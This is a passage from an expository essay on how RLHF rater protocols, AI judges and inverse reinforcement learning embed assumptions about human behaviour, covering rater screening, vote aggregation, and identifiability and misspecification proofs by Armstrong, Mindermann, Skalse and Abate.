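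Collecting judgements from raters replaces some of these guesses about users with guesses about raters. Two protocols from 2022, OpenAI's for InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT) and Anthropic's for an early assistant, are useful examples because their developers described them in some detail. Coyne (2026) compares them in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

When recruiting raters, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This assumes that the researchers' answers are the ones the system should learn, and that someone who agrees with them on the test will agree with them elsewhere. If the researchers had used a job application letter as a test item and missed that it named the wrong company, they would have marked down the applicants who noticed. Anthropic did not filter by agreement and chose workers mainly for the sophistication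 and variety of their conversations with the assistant. This assumes that people who write interesting conversations are also good judges of the replies.

OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", while Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne points out that a rater following OpenAI's instruction might apply company policy, her own opinion or her community's standards. He suspects this ambiguity helps explain why raters so often disagree, but he has no experimental evidence for it.

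Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. The writer may prefer an answer that agrees with them. The two jobs are hard to separate in a long conversation, because the conversation can't continue until the writer replies. Using the writer's votes assumes that someone who asks for an opinion on their own letter, for example, can judge the answers as a stranger would.

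Some protocols let raters declare a tie. Anthropic's early protocol used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to lean one way. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 raters prefer the warm answer B, 200 prefer the accurate answer A and 400 see no difference. If the developer allows ties and discards them, B gets two thirds of the remaining votes and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.69 higher than A's. If the developer forbids ties and the undecided raters choose at random, B gets 60% and leads by 0.41. If the undecided raters all pick B because it is longer, it gets 80% and leads by 1.39. A forced choice therefore distorts the result most when undecided raters share a habit.

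Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight-point ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a rater who barely preferred B counted as much as one who found A useless. An older doubt is whether raters always have a preference to report. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who think "preference" may be only a convenient name for a mixture of habits, norms and duties. If they are right, forcing raters to choose may create the preferences it is meant to record.

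The developer also decides how long raters get for each pair. Lambert lists "prefix bias" among the common faults of preference data, meaning that the beginning of an answer disproportionately affects the vote, and hurried reading may be one cause. In the typical contract he describes, a data company delivers judgements weekly for about six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches. They assume that raters get better at the task with practice, but raters could also be learning what the customer likes.

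Raters can't see everything that matters, however long they look. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched videos of robots and judged whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score for robot arms doing tasks such as pressing a button. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots assisting patients, where success can depend on the force of a touch, and 0.26 for humanoids. Rater error may not fully explain the humanoid figure, since a robot could earn the humanoid reward by hopping backwards. Similarly, a chat rater with the letter in front of her can check the company name, but she can't check whether the user gets the job.

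Finally, the developer combines the votes. If 731 of 1,000 raters choose B, a majority rule records a win for B and discards the other 269 votes as mistakes, while averaging records that 73.1% chose B. The choice depends on whether the developer thinks the votes are meant to identify the better response or to measure how raters' preferences differ.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what annotation is for. On the extension account, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge everything, so a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. On the evidence account, raters know something the designers don't, either a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority account, raters are entitled to decide because they represent the public, as a small legislature might, even where there is no correct answer. He argues that each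 account requires a different protocol.

| What raters provide | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among raters | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement among raters | A majority is usually enough |
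| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

How designers should treat the votes on the application letter depends on what they wanted from the raters. Designers who hold the extension account can read the letter, notice the company name and overrule all 731 votes for B. If they wanted evidence about the letter, proofreaders would have been the right people to hire. If they wanted to know how much warmth people like, the 73.1% result stands without correction.

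The case for trusting a majority of raters on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, and it holds only if the typical rater can spot the mistake. If raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and larger groups do better. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Only 27% of the raters chose the answer that caught the error in the letter, so hiring more of them would make the wrong verdict almost certain.

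Developers mix the accounts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", which plainly fits the extension account, but they also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups. Coyne treats this as a minor inconsistency, but it may not be one, because he allows that designers can want raters to track something beyond the designers' own opinions, and the researchers may have wanted that. He classes Anthropic's 2022 protocol as evidence, though its researchers made the workers less independent by discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel. It would be worse if a developer removed raters who disagreed with its staff and then presented the result as the public's judgement, because the public would seem to share responsibility for decisions the developer had made itself.

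Coyne recommends separate protocols for separate questions. Designers could set the assistant's tone, experts could judge the dose of a medicine, a sample of the community could judge what counts as offensive, and a representative panel could decide whether the assistant should take sides on a political controversy. He admits that this costs more and that somebody must still decide how many points of tone are worth one point of accuracy. Ordinary RLHF involves the same trade-off but doesn't require anyone to state it, so making it explicit is an argument for his proposal.

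### When a machine replaces the rater

Developers increasingly let a language model compare the answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model does this by applying written principles. Coyne sees a mixture of accounts here, because choosing the principles extends the designers' judgement, while the model's understanding of a word such as "harmful" comes from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on. The method therefore assumes that the people who write the principles can foresee how a model will apply their wording, much as someone who writes a reward must foresee how a robot will earn it. It also assumes that the training text reflects the standards people would apply to this particular answer, although people wrote that text for other purposes.

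An AI judge does not get tired, and it might well catch the company name. But the judge is often a chat model trained on human preferences, so it may have learned the raters' preference for warmth. Some variants change where the principles come from. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose them, and in Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts them from existing human votes. The second variant could produce a principle such as "prefer the longer answer", which a developer could at least read and remove.

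A rubric is more specific than a principle. It lists what a good answer to one request should contain and how many points each item earns, and an AI judge scores the answer against it. For the letter, a rubric might give five points for finding the wrong company name, one for a friendly tone and one for each further useful tip. Its author has to know in advance what matters to the user. If the author overlooks the company name, even a careful judge will award no points for finding it. Adding up the points causes the same problem as in the grid world, where participants judged each state separately. A point for each useful tip is reasonable on its own, but an answer with six trivial tips would outscore one that only found the error.

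In some domains a program can check the answer without any judge. Lambert describes preference data in which the chosen answer to a mathematics problem is correct and the rejected one is wrong. Another kind uses instructions that a program can verify, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. Developers can produce the pairs by giving a model the same request with and without the instruction, and marking the answer that follows the instruction as chosen. Raters' habits have little influence on such data. The remaining assumption is that users want what they literally asked for and that the checkable part of the request is the part they care about.

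AI judges, like raters, can only judge what they see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a method in which a model rates a robot's success from still frames of a video. The method performed less consistently on the patient-care and humanoid tasks, and the researchers suspect that the frames leave out necessary information. A revised version, which gives the judge data on the robot's state among other changes, ranked above all but one of the older methods, even though most of them had access to the benchmark's score. So a judge with better information can do well, at least by the benchmark's score, which robots can sometimes earn without doing the task properly.

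To train an assistant on whole conversations, a developer can also replace the user with a second language model, and a judge or a program then scores the result. The second model's instructions serve as the model of human behaviour, because they determine whether the simulated user explains what she wants, notices mistakes, loses patience or enjoys flattery. If the instructions mention the wrong company name, the simulated applicant may complain when the assistant misses it. Otherwise she will say thank you and leave, as the real applicant would, and the conversation will look like a success.

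Even a much simpler simulated person contains assumptions about human behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested a method in which a robot asks its designer which states to visit or avoid. In small grid worlds, the robot needed only a few questions and never violated the designer's expectations. But a program played the designer and answered from the correct list of states, so the designer never misunderstood a question or changed her mind. The method also received an exact description of the designer's mistaken beliefs, which a real robot would have to learn.

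Recent sources show that all these substitutes for raters are possible, but contain less evidence of how much developers rely on them. Coyne calls AI feedback a major new trend, largely because it costs less than human feedback. Lambert writes that many new RLHF projects use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human data, and that much of the remaining human work is writing requests and solving difficult tasks. He also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown. Human judgement is still used, since professional workforces produce datasets for the most popular models. The use of rubrics and simulated users is even harder to measure, because a developer can mention them without saying how much of the training they account for.

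### What developers disclose about raters

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences for training models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Some of the secrecy is commercial, since a small data contract costs around $500,000 and the standard terms often bar the buyer from publishing the data.

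OpenAI's 2022 account is unusually informative because it includes the instructions, the screening rule and whose preferences the researchers wanted. Meta's report on Llama 2 described 14 stages of data collection. But Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for their choices of raters, instructions and voting rules. Descriptions of hand-written rewards have been no more thorough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers on autonomous driving and found that only one fully described its reward and the related settings. The reviewers had to write to the other nine papers' authors.

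Social media is a partial exception. Twitter (now X) was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Slashdot reported that in August 2026 X released much more code, including the weights for different user signals. Outsiders can therefore see how much weight the company gives a reply, but they can't check whether that weight is right because, as the Institute explains, a score affects a post's reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and measuring that requires experiments on the platform.

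For chat assistants, outsiders often lack even the equivalent of the reward weights. To judge the protocol behind the 731 votes for B, they would need to know how long raters had, whether raters could declare a tie, and what happened to the minority's votes. Most of all, they would need to know how the company screened raters, because otherwise they can't tell whether 73.1% describes the people it asked or only those who already agreed with its researchers.

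## Proofs about inferring goals from behaviour without assumptions

A computer can't work out what people want from a record of their behaviour alone, however long the record is. The developer must also assume something about how those people turn wants into actions. A developer who is concerned about how much the usual formulas and protocols assume about people therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming nothing.

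Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) start with an easy case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and knows that it is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward. Even then, many reward functions fit. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy, including the observed one, is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any constant reward also makes every policy optimal.

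To choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour, Ng and Russell picked the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. They also favoured rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These criteria are sensible, but they amount to assuming that people care strongly about a small number of things.

Another remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. A driver who takes the motorway to work may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and watching her on a fast road with traffic lights would help show which. Amin and Singh suggest asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. They also proved that one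 environment can be enough if the observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward is worth. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a test for whether a given set of people and environments is sufficient.

These guarantees depend on knowing how the person chooses. Cao and colleagues assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to Boltzmann choices. Without such an assumption, observing the person in more environments doesn't help to infer their goals.

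### One meal, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. It does the job of a human model. The person's policy is then

π = p(R)

The observer wants to infer a person's reward function R from their policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

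Suppose a canteen offers soup and pizza, and one customer always takes the soup. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for soup | Reward for pizza | Her choice | What an assistant serving this reward would order for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the meal with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Soup | Soup |
| Anti-rational: takes the meal with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Soup | Pizza |
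| Indifferent: takes soup whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Soup | Either |

The anti-rational row negates both the planner and the reward, and the two minus signs cancel. All three rows predict soup every day, so observing more lunches could not distinguish between them, yet an assistant would act differently depending on which row it used.

Observing more varied behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose another customer always orders whichever meal the menu lists first. He may enjoy deciding quickly, or he may love soup or pizza but never read past the first item. Reordering the menu won't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same choice from any menu.

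Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it is given. This planner is compatible with every reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule any reward out.

The Boltzmann formula contains the same ambiguity. If β is 1, the 731 votes for the flattering answer B put it one point above A. A β of −1 fits the votes equally well but puts B one point below A, because raters with a negative β tend to pick the answer they like less. Developers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, an assumption so plausible that it is easy to overlook.

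Caution doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and an assistant that knows nothing about the first customer's reward orders her soup. If she values soup at −1 and pizza at 1, she loses 2 points, the largest loss possible. Choosing between the two by coin toss limits the average loss to 1 in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to any environment. It shows that whatever a system does without knowing the reward, it loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function.

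### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that, when we infer goals from behaviour, this rule does not exclude even silly theories, such as the theory that the diner is anti-rational.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. A thousand sevens in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print 7 a thousand times. A program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain nearly all of them, so their complexity is high.

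Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is a million bits long, and converting one kind of description into another takes at most 100 more bits. Any program that produces a planner and reward that fit her behaviour can be converted into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward. So a program for a pair that fits must be at least 999,900 bits long. If it were shorter, adding 100 bits would give a program for the policy that is shorter than a million bits.

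Building a pair from the policy is also easy. One such pair is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each thing the person would do anyway and 0 for everything else. Negating both this planner and its reward gives an anti-rational version. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because they reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. Each takes at most 1,000,100 bits to describe, which is within 200 bits of the minimum, so preferring the simplest pair gives little reason to reject them.

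A second result applies to every pair, including the correct one. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Even a search that found the correct explanation would therefore also find its exact opposite, with about the same simplicity.

The phrase "at most 100 more bits" is the weak point, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, and every other pair takes a huge program. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which the conversions are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, since finding the action with the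 highest reward takes only a short loop. An invented language that avoids this condition would need to have the answer built in, so its designer would already have to know the answer.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves the probability with each extra bit, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. A simplicity rule could therefore make the rational diner much more likely than the anti-rational one. It could just as well do the opposite, for instance in a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number and none for finding the largest. Either result would come from the language and not from what the diner did at lunch.

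Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest. In an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a shorter version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he finds it suggestive.

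### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but a sensible pair, one that matches human judgements of what the person wants and where she goes wrong, might be close to it too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, but they call this a conjecture.

Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to describe human error in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner has to include this bias, get its size right and account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, because they involve no judgement about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that such judgements vary between cultures, between people in one culture and even within one person, who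 may change her mind about what was rational after hearing an argument. Any sensible pair would have to settle all these questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and have not found one.

These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the person's behaviour, which is complicated too. If people act on goals that they pursue imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by calculating what those goals and imperfections lead to. The sensible pair would then be no more complicated than the behaviour, and anyone who had this program could extract the person's goals from it with little extra code. Nobody has managed this, but that is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because nobody has had a complete record of a person's behaviour to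 try it on.

The conjecture is therefore open, but the result about opposite signs doesn't depend on it. That result alone means simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

### What survives the proofs

The results apply to interpreting behaviour, not to predicting it. All the explanations in the meals table correctly predict soup and differ only on what the customer wants.

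The proofs also don't make all human models equally good. The theorem works only because it allows any planner, including ones constructed to fit the observed behaviour. If a developer commits to a particular planner, behaviour can refute it. Bradley-Terry, for instance, requires the gaps between scores to add up, so votes that break this rule are evidence against the model. But behaviour can't show that a surviving model gives the right reward.

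The result about losses describes the worst case. It establishes that the assistant does badly under some reward function, but not how likely anyone is to have that function. For example, an observer who assumes that people aren't trying to eat the worst lunch available will rarely be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems.

### Which assumptions to add

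Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these, so someone has to choose them. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed assuming that people's actions serve their goals much better than random actions would. This rules out the anti-rational diner, but not the one whose only goal is to do whatever she does. Another reader asked what would happen if people were unknowingly making some catastrophe more likely than random actions would. A system relying on the assumption might conclude that people want the catastrophe.

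They also disagreed about how many assumptions would be needed. The first reader thought that a few ordinary observations would rule out most harmful reward functions, for example that he used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many simpler than the right one would remain, so a developer who kept adding examples would end up writing the right one by hand. They did not settle the matter. Armstrong's reply is persuasive if the aim is to recover everything a person values, but less so for a canteen assistant that only has to order lunch.

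*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what she likes under two different assumptions. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about the rest. With soup, pizza and salad on offer, the observer learns that she likes soup best but not whether she would mind getting salad. If the observer instead assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred rewards is limited by an amount that depends on how often she has been in each situation. This guarantee is stronger, but the assumption is less realistic, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the rewards perfectly.

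Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This would explain many apparent biases, such as acting from habit, which saves the effort of planning. The customer who takes the first meal on the menu may think that both meals are fine and that reading on isn't worth the trouble, in which case an assistant should conclude that he has no strong preference. The anti-rational diner looks implausible under this assumption, because finding the worst meal takes as much thought as finding the best one. Decisions people made after longer thought would also be better evidence of what they want.

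This approach replaces simplicity with a claim about people that researchers can use to generate and test hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "may avoid" the problem. The approach is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a version in which biases count as good use of limited resources in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

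### Evidence other than choices

Asking people about their goals does not avoid the difficulty, because a complete record of what someone would do includes everything she would say, so the theorem covers speech as well. If the diner says she loves soup, an anti-rational planner can explain that too, as the statement that serves her goals worst. Taking her at her word requires assuming that she is sincere and knows her own tastes. That is usually reasonable when a diner talks about food, but more doubtful when a rater explains why she preferred the warmer of two answers.

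Tasks with known goals are another source of evidence. If an experimenter pays people for correct answers, their errors are evidence about their planner, provided that they want the money and make similar errors when nobody is paying. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from such data algorithmically. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang assigned a goal to 211 participants in a randomised trial. Everyone judged routes for a cartoon elf who had to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. Some were told that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, and this changed their feedback, whether they compared routes, corrected them or interrupted them. A system that ignored these beliefs could have concluded that the second group preferred longer routes. The researchers could attribute the difference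 to beliefs because they had set the goal themselves, whereas a developer collecting votes on chatbot answers has not set the voters' goals.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and think that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and think that she will lose. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it uses Bob's confidence and calls when the odds look bad, she wants to flatter him. But this works only if the observer can tell which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob. Unlike the variables in some computer programs, the parts of a brain don't have names that show what they represent.

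Someone can fully understand how an agent chooses its actions and still not know its goal. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. The switch may have forced the machine away from what it wanted, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants. The machine's program is completely known, but it fits all three descriptions. The same problem arises with recommender systems when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the advertisement informed a preference or overrode one.

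### Assumptions that people already share

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that the theorem applies to humans as well as computers, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observation alone. For example, anyone who sees the user paste a job application letter into a chat assistant will suppose that he wants the job and that he would be upset to learn he had named the wrong company. A developer could try to give a system the same assumptions instead of inventing new ones.

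Language models make this more practical than it was in 2017, because they train on enormous amounts of text in which people interpret one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such models may have learned roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful", but consider them poor models of people on their own and would combine them with a more structured model of human thought. This approach accepts that assumptions are necessary and takes them from human culture, so it inherits the disagreements between cultures that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and any mistakes people generally make about each other.

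### Is there a true reward to find?

Trying to infer a person's true reward makes sense only if she has one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, and sometimes can't rank the options. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other without being indifferent between them, which a single number for each option can't represent.

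They propose to model a decision in three stages instead. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these against each other where she can, and finally acts. On this view, the many reward functions that fit her behaviour are different approximations, and none is the true one. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly argued that no split into planner and reward is true, though some are more useful than others, but conceded that measuring usefulness also requires assumptions.

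Dropping the true reward leaves more to infer, because the observer has to find out which standards a person applies and how she trades them off. Many combinations will produce the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not be enough to infer the standards behind them. In the letter example, the 731 votes for the warm answer could come from raters who value kindness above accuracy, or from raters who care most about accuracy and missed the wrong company name.

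## Proofs about what happens when the assumed human model is wrong

No simple model describes people exactly, so a developer needs to know which errors are harmless. Proofs show that assuming the wrong β for everyone does no harm, but assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can, in theory, make the inferred reward useless.

### When two rewards count as equivalent

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two human models. A person has a true reward R*, and a process g turns it into the behaviour that an observer sees. The observer assumes a different process f and looks for a reward R_H that would have produced the same behaviour:

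f(R_H) = g(R*)

The observer has unlimited data, so every remaining error comes from the model or from ambiguity that no data could remove. The assumed model is robust to an error if R_H is always equivalent to R*.

Two rewards are "equivalent" here in a weaker sense if the same policies are optimal under both, and in a stricter sense if both rank all possible policies in the same order. The stricter sense matters because training seldom finds an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

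Skalse and Abate proved that only three kinds of change to a reward, alone or combined, preserve the whole order of policies. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is raising the reward for one possible result of an action and lowering it for another, so that the action's average reward stays the same. The third is potential shaping, which adds a reward for entering a state and subtracts it for leaving, adjusted for the delay. For example, suppose someone values a reward one step away at 95% of an immediate one. Giving her 95 points for entering a bakery and taking away 100 when she leaves one step later makes no difference to her.

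### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate examined the three most common human models in inverse reinforcement learning. The optimal model assumes that the person makes no mistakes. The Boltzmann model assumes that she chooses each action as if she would act perfectly afterwards. The maximum-entropy model assumes that she values randomness for its own sake, including the randomness of her later choices. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are the same when she makes only one choice.

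| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the right policies optimal | Errors that still leave all policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three. The person's serious mistakes need not be rarer than her minor ones, as long as she chooses the best action more often than any other. Most raters who judged the application letter chose the worse answer, so this theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

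The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β only when β is the same in every situation. In the earlier example, where raters judged tone more reliably than facts, the reward model ranked both pairs correctly but got the trade-off between warmth and accuracy wrong.

The model that assumes a person acts optimally fails the stricter standard even when it is true, because her optimal behaviour does not reveal which of two suboptimal policies she would prefer.

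### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the environment

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a woman usually walks straight home, which is worth 1 point to her, rather than going through the bakery, which is worth nothing. The observer thinks her discount factor is 0.95, but it is 0.9.

One reward that fits her behaviour gives no points for the bakery. Another gives 95 points for entering it and deducts 100 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.95, the trip is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0 points under the second reward too, so the observer cannot tell the two apart. At her real discount factor of 0.9, the second reward makes the trip worth 95 − 0.9 × 100 = 5 points. An assistant that pursued this reward with that discount factor would send her through the bakery every day.

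In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) overturned their own 2022 expectation that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. A distance of about 0.5 means the rewards are essentially unrelated. Skalse and Abate prefer this measure to the plain numerical distance in an earlier worst-case analysis by Hong and colleagues, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes all its numbers without changing the order of the policies.

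Researchers have proved that if the assumed and real discount factors differ at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. For example, suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the real one is 0.949, and a reward function adds 4,750 points for entering a bakery and deducts 5,000 for leaving one step later. With discounting, the two cancel out at 0.95 but leave a false value of 5 points at 0.949.

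A similar theorem covers mistakes about how the environment works. Skalse and Abate give an example with slippery ground, illustrated here with added numbers. A woman steers a robot on ground where pressing "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. She dislikes moving straight right (−1) but likes moving diagonally (+2), so pressing "right" is worth 1 point on average. An observer who thinks the ground is firm sees her press "right" and wrongly concludes that she likes moving straight right.

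These are worst cases, and the bakery reward is absurd. The example wouldn't apply to an observer who ruled out such rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the counterexamples, but the restriction would be another assumption about people, and the remaining rewards would have to include the true one. The theorems show that nobody can guarantee accurate inference without such restrictions, but they don't show that typical errors are large.

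The discount result also has little bearing on a reward model that scores one complete chatbot answer, because that score involves no delay. It matters more when a system learns from what people do over time. In that setting, the usual models may have the wrong form of discounting as well as the wrong rate. Most of them assume that each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people instead discount hyperbolically, which means that a short delay matters more to them when it starts now than when it starts next year.

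The quantitative sequel contains another negative result: under any continuous human model, a small error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. A model is continuous if a small change in reward causes only a small change in behaviour. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time but the record shows 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error on the scale from 0 to 1.

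But the scale does not measure how much she cares. Her choices alone do not show whether she is nearly indifferent or cares a great deal and chooses unreliably, and getting the wrong drink is a small loss to her in the first case but a larger one in the second.

### Raters who want different things

In these theorems the behaviour comes from one person, but RLHF pools feedback from many people, usually without identifying them in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not available to the learning algorithm, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

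Given unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs of answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks the answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers.

The Borda count can differ from average welfare even with only two answers. Suppose that 60% of raters gain 1 point from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 5. The average effect of choosing A is

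0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better by 1.4 points on average. If every rater votes for the answer she prefers, A gets 60% of the votes, and the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The votes do not record that the minority had far more at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves them a little reading, but poorer students who don't hear about the grant may be unable to afford college.

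Less reliable raters would have helped in the two-answer example. If everyone followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the majority would often vote against its slight preference, while the minority would almost never vote against its strong one. A would then get only 44% of the votes, and the reward model would correctly score B higher, although by 0.24 instead of 1.4. How strongly people prefer an answer affects their votes only through their mistakes, so a developer who trains raters to be more consistent may remove that information.

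If the minority lost only half a point from A, the average would favour A by 0.4, but perfectly consistent raters would still vote the same way. No algorithm could therefore tell from their votes alone which option has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every algorithm that learns only from such comparisons gets the order of average utilities wrong in some cases. They do not claim that the average is always the right goal, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

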